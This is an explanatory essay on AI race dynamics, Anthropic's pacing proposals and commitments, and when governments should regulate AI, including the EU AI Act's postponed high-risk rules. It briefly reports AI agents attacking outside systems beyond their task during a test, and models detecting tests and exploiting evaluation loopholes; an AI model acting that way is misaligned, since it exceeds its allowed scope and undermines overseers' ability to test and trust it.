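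| | Tan | *Racing to Ruin* | *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| If one side holds back | The rival deploys anyway | A rational rival stops once it notices | The rival catches up and may then slow down |
| Resuming after a stop | Possible until the rival deploys | Impossible | Possible |
| What time contributes | Safer AGI, if both wait | Nothing by itself | Safety research catches up |
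| Effect of greater danger | None on the choice to lead | An earlier stop | Favours pacing |

A firm that stops for good can lose everything to a rival that carries on. If it can resume, it loses only the ground it gives up before it notices that the rival has carried on. The threat to resume also gives the rival a reason to stay slow, and a firm that had bound itself never to race could not make that threat. Fudenberg and Koh show that, at moderate levels of risk, the threat alone sustains pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing.

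Real AI companies can pause and restart, as in the later model, but they can also hide progress. A company that trains in secret can build a lead before its rivals respond, so at intermediate risk, pacing lasts only if that delay is short. Tan's assumptions fit best at the very end of a race, when a single deployment could decide the outcome. Tan also expects good monitoring to reduce racing in the earlier stages but trigger a sprint once a lagging player sees that its rival is about to win.

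### What would the extra time be for?

Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Such tools would have option value because governments could build them now and decide later whether to use them.

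In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that September for slowing down, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and during a test that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies, setting common limits on the pace of progress within democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian states.

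Amodei had opposed earlier calls for a pause because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In the running example's terms, a pause then would have been a wait without news. Current models are good subjects for this research, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research (work on making AI do what its developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. His point is fair, but it could also justify postponing a slowdown indefinitely, because next year's models will always be more instructive than this year's.

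In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause but proposes legislation. It would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment.

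In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that a 60–90-day wait for every new model from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and the group wants a much longer slowdown. Even so, they are far short of Amodei's year or two.

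They may also understate the value of the training delay. Anthropic said it delayed training so it could first improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Better security can be worth having even if the next model arrives almost on time.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China was determined to race, the US would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. The plan depends on the US being able to undo the pause, and on the view that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the US lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

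Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Anthropic offering to slow to 85 when it ought to stop. Slowing down does help if the driver can see the edge in time to brake, so the disagreement is largely about whether tests would reveal a dangerous model before it did serious harm.

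The most common argument against slowing down is that a rival, usually China, would press ahead. Tan assumes the same of the follower. Amodei accepts this as a reason not to stop, but not as a reason against moderate pacing combined with export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the US lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. A very short delay uses up little of that lead but also adds little time for safety work.

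Delay also means lost benefits, which Amodei feels personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Critics such as Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. This objection is hard to avoid because pacing AI development would fail unless the rules also bound newcomers, and incumbents would want such rules.

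### Which promises bind?

A promise is a commitment in Schelling's sense only if others can see it and whoever made it either cannot break it or would be worse off for breaking it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, looked like such a commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the new system was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

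Anthropic's pledge was public, but the company could rewrite it without anyone else's consent, risking only its reputation. Schelling's house buyer, by contrast, had to persuade a third party to cancel the bet. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July.

Anthropic's reason for the change was preemption. In a passage of the policy quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, it argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This takes the rivals' behaviour as given, as Tan does. Yet Amodei also defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. Both views can be true if rivals copy practices that require little sacrifice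 and ignore those that require a lot, but a pause requires about as much sacrifice as any practice could. Anthropic could have met the objection without giving up the pledge entirely by promising to pause if named rivals did the same, provided each company could check on the others.

Some of the newer promises are more binding than others. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Nobody outside can observe that belief, so the statement doesn't restrict the company. The training delay is a real sacrifice, but it expires by itself, and a commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked how outsiders could tell it from an ordinary gap between training runs. Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment, which leaves the company free to end it.

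Outside evaluators working inside the company come closer to what Schelling had in mind, because they can report a broken promise. They would also shorten the lag that makes secret racing attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Anthropic invited them voluntarily. The November essay also calls for a law that would let the government block dangerous training runs and releases, so the company would no longer have the final decision. So far, the law is only a proposal.

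## When governments put off AI rules

A government that hesitates to regulate AI can use the same argument as an investor who hesitates to build. Rinehart (2025) makes this argument in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. A regulator can use its authority now or wait until it knows more, so the flexibility it gives up by making a new rule counts against that rule. Existing law still applies to AI while governments wait. Rinehart counts more than 500 regulations, standards and other federal documents that bear on AI, in addition to court cases on algorithmic discrimination and government powers to protect consumers and recall products. Companies do face legal uncertainty in the meantime, and some ask for federal rules to end it, but Rinehart thinks hasty state laws could leave everyone worse off.

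Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, explain why mistakes in early AI laws might last. Once a law is in force, companies reorganise around it, and people who make their living from compliance want to keep it. A large market's rules can also spread a mistake to other places. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and manufacturers met it with potentially toxic flame retardants whose health harms became clear only later. Dickinson and Frazier prefer the common law, in which judges apply general standards such as reasonable care to new facts. A court can hold a company liable for a chatbot's defamatory statements without a statute on chatbots, and the lawsuit also brings out facts about what went wrong.

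This case for waiting assumes that a bad rule is hard to repeal, that governments will learn more over time, and that they will still be able to act once they have.

### Repealing a law and passing one

Legislators struggle to write AI rules that last. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that took more than a set amount of computing power and more than $100 million to train. Dickinson and Frazier expect computing thresholds to catch many more models than legislators intended. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, expect them to catch too few, because cheaply trained models keep improving. Within months of the legislature passing the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Had the bill become law, correcting its dollar figure would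 have required another bill, whereas an agency could have updated its own definition much faster.

In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser counter that governments get more than one attempt, since they can amend a rule when they know more. The two scholars concede that institutions tend to prefer stability to revision.

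Repealing a law takes much the same majority as passing one, so legislators who are too slow to remove a bad rule will probably also be too slow to pass a good one when the evidence arrives. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became US law in 2023.

In the running example, a good rule benefits society by 80, a bad one harms it by 40, and the two are equally likely. Legislators will learn next year which kind they have, but with probability q they will be deadlocked by then and unable to pass or repeal anything. If they wait, a deadlock prevents them from passing a good rule, so waiting is worth 40 − 40q. If they pass the rule now, a deadlock prevents them from repealing a bad one. Assuming a bad rule does no harm if it is repealed next year, passing the rule now is worth 40 − 20q, which is better than waiting whenever q is above zero. If a good rule's benefit were 40 and a bad rule's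 harm were 80, waiting would be better for any such q.

By the time a bad rule is repealed, firms have usually spent money complying with it. If they have spent an amount c, the early rule beats waiting only when c is less than 40q/(1 − q), where q is the chance of deadlock. That limit is 10 if the chance of deadlock is one in five. The risk of deadlock is therefore a reason to choose the starting point that would do less damage if it became permanent, which is not always waiting.

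Dickinson and Frazier suggest sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it. These clauses stop a bad rule from surviving through inertia, but they also let a good rule expire if legislators deadlock. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American politicians would do the work such clauses require, because politicians gain more from visible action than from revisiting old decisions.

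### Knowledge that comes too late

David Collingridge described the difficulty with the other two premises in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments could change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy depends on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Dust was visible, so the authorities could deal with it. Nobody could predict the car's larger social consequences with enough confidence to justify controls, and by the time those consequences were obvious, whole towns and industries depended on cars.

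Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that stay easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly and can be fixed with little trouble, rather than rely on better forecasting or wait for certainty. By that standard, passing a rigid early law and leaving a technology alone until everyone depends on it are both poor choices.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments regulating AI. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no policy, but some of its findings suggest that waiting alone may not bring better evidence. AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which has made testing before release less reliable. A regulator who waits a year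 may therefore face more capable models with less reliable tests. Other evidence does accumulate over time, such as reports of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks and facts that emerge from lawsuits, but it comes from harm that people have already suffered.

Existing law also leaves gaps. Winter and Bullock cite Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. They write that releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal, though it might have done significant harm. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new, systemic risks may call for narrow and temporary statutes.

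Governments can also lose the power to act for political reasons. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the most advanced AI to report their safety tests and security measures to the government. It abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. In 2025, Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the provision because it would have blocked state regulation without putting anything in its place.

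Rinehart's argument therefore works best for an agency that already has the legal power, staff and information it would need. A legislature that has not yet created such an agency has a much weaker option.

### Preparing without restricting

Winter and Bullock agree with Rinehart that governments should hold off on restrictive rules, because nobody can yet predict what very advanced AI will do. But they think there is a real possibility that AI will transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and within ten years. They also think that some government oversight of such a technology is inevitable, given its military uses, and that the ability to provide it takes years to build. They call their strategy "radical optionality". Governments would start on several things now:

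- Developers would report sensitive safety information to a government office and publish the rest, and outside auditors would later check it. Winter and Bullock put the burden of the abandoned Commerce Department rule at about five companies each sending an email every few months.
- Employees could report serious dangers without fear of dismissal, even if their company had broken no law.
- Governments would hire more experts than they currently need and expand their own testing of AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its US counterpart, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little.
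- Governments would help companies protect their models from theft, since a regulator cannot control a model that a foreign state has already copied.
- Agencies would have the legal power to update definitions and rules as the technology changes.

A government that merely waits will have the same staff and powers next year as it has now. The government Winter and Bullock describe also leaves developers mostly free, but it builds its capacity to judge the danger and respond to it. If this capacity takes three years to build, and a danger becomes unmistakable two years before it does serious harm, a government that starts building only when the danger is unmistakable will be a year late, however good its judgement. Preparation raises the value of the later decision, as the pilot project does in Tewari's model. Even Rinehart says that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks,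 and regulators can hardly detect such risks without reports and tests.

The "radical" part is that Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit, arguing that the stakes would justify a programme with only a 5 per cent chance of helping. This is a good reason for governments to spend much more than they do now, but it does not help them choose between programmes, because nearly all of them would meet the 5 per cent standard.

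Some critics would say that preparation does too little and prefer, for example, a licensing system that allows companies to develop only AI they have already proved safe. In a later article, Bullock (2026) accepts that this view is reasonable for anyone confident that strict rules would do more good than harm, but replies that preparation would still improve on the status quo. Winter and Bullock add that bans and treaties have no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want them should support preparation in the meantime. That is persuasive unless preparation competes with those measures for political attention, since legislators who have just passed a reporting law may feel that they have dealt with AI.

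Others fear that officials with new powers will find excuses to use them, or that a government will use them against its opponents. Winter and Bullock answer that their proposals mostly concern information and staff, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, which they think the US government has already abused to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. These replies are more convincing for reporting duties and whistleblower protection than for flexible rule-making powers, because any power strong enough to stop a dangerous model could also ruin a company that the government dislikes.

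Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate once the need is clear. The hardest objection, which Bullock acknowledges, is that people may not agree on when that is. A reader commenting on Bullock's article called this the harder problem. Firms have the same trouble with exploratory projects when nobody can prove they have failed. AI companies would lose from restrictions, and most evidence of danger can be disputed, so a government could keep preparing indefinitely.

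### Laws that wait for a signal

Legislators could set the conditions for new rules in advance. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect only after a specified event, and Skladany makes them the basis of *Adaptive AI Laws*. Legislators would pass laws now that stay dormant until AI has a particular effect or reaches a particular capability. If AI destroyed many jobs, for example, extra unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich would begin automatically. Other rules would tighten limits on training data or access as models became more powerful.

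Several AI companies have made voluntary promises of this kind, but Skladany considers them insufficient because they cover only some developers, carry no penalties and let each company decide what is safe enough.

Normally, restrictions take effect only if a majority agrees to them, but if a law contains a trigger, they take effect when it is met unless a majority stops them. Much depends on what the trigger measures. National employment figures already exist and do not come from AI companies, but it may be hard to show that AI caused a change in them. A capability test is easier to manipulate, since developers know the threshold and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Thresholds also go out of date, as the one in SB 1047 did.

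Skladany says that adaptive laws would tell companies in advance what to expect, and that legislators could always change them. These two advantages are in tension. If legislators can easily move a trigger, companies have a strong incentive to lobby them as it approaches. If they cannot, a badly chosen trigger becomes one of the lasting mistakes that Dickinson and Frazier warn about.

Dickinson and Frazier propose a different kind of trigger, the sunrise clause, which delays a law until the authorities can enforce it properly. Unlike a trigger tied to danger, which protects the public against a government that waits too long, a sunrise clause protects companies against rules that nobody can yet apply. But if the government prepares slowly, it also delays the public's protection.

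### An early rule: home taping

Winter and Bullock's example of a premature rule is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress worried that digital recorders would let people make endless perfect copies of music, so it required manufacturers to build in a system that blocked copies of copies and to pay a levy on recorders and blank media. The personal computer made the Act mostly obsolete almost at once. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, largely because the device copied music from computer hard drives.

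The Act is still in force, which fits the claim that statutes outlast their purpose. It also supports the view that legislators are bad at predicting technology. But it is weak evidence that early mistakes later obstruct innovation, because digital music developed on devices the Act did not cover. The furniture rule did more lasting damage, though it was not a hasty response to a new technology.

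Winter and Bullock think the US government's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks better in hindsight. But the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki uses the internet as an example of Collingridge's dilemma, because governments did not foresee how states and others would use it to spread disinformation and restrict democratic freedoms. Both views can be right, since early rules might have stifled the internet without preventing these harms.

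### A postponed rule: high-risk AI in Europe

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its obligations begin in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. A second category, high-risk AI, includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, as well as safety components in products such as surgical robots, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The EU has postponed the Act's requirements for these systems, which cover matters such as risk management, data quality and monitoring after sale.

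In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a readiness trigger for the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to the law firm CMS, the rules would have applied 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other support were available, or on a final date if that took too long. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* criticized the proposal for giving businesses no firm date to plan for. The final law replaced the trigger with fixed delays, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

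| | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses such as hiring, credit and exams | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators chose the latest dates that the proposal would have allowed. Companies gained certainty, but the EU gave up the chance to start sooner if the standards were ready early. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main obligations would have begun. The EU took only eight months to move a date fixed in law, which suggests that legislators could also move a trigger they later found inconvenient.

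The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the necessary authorities. It argues that compliance without these standards and authorities would have cost much more than expected. Politics also played a part. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision to revise the Act, and campaigners blamed business lobbying.

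The delay is only partly an example of waiting to learn, because the official reasons for it concern readiness, not doubts about whether the rules are right. It could still be worthwhile if standards arrive and make compliance cheaper. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and criticizes the EU for delaying the rules without fixing this. Meanwhile, job and loan applicants will lack the Act's high-risk protections for another sixteen months. Other laws still apply to them, but the Commission itself considers those laws insufficient.

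The delay could also have lasting effects, because the high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. Under the European Union's exemption, a company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The original Act already exempted older systems, but the postponement gives companies another sixteen months, or twelve for products, to qualify. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

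Soares (2026) collected warnings about this in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, before the amendment passed. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that companies would have an incentive to launch their riskiest systems early, since the Act places the most obligations on those.

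As of December 2026, there is little evidence that companies have rushed products to market to get the exemption. The exemption is in the law, but the rush is a prediction, and there appear to be no published figures on how many companies have brought a launch forward. It is also early to look, only four months after the original deadline, because the incentive will be strongest as December 2027 approaches. How long the exemption lasts will depend on what regulators count as a significant change. A company that rebuilds its hiring software around a new AI model every year may soon lose the exemption, while one that leaves an old system alone could keep it for as long as customers keep buying the system.
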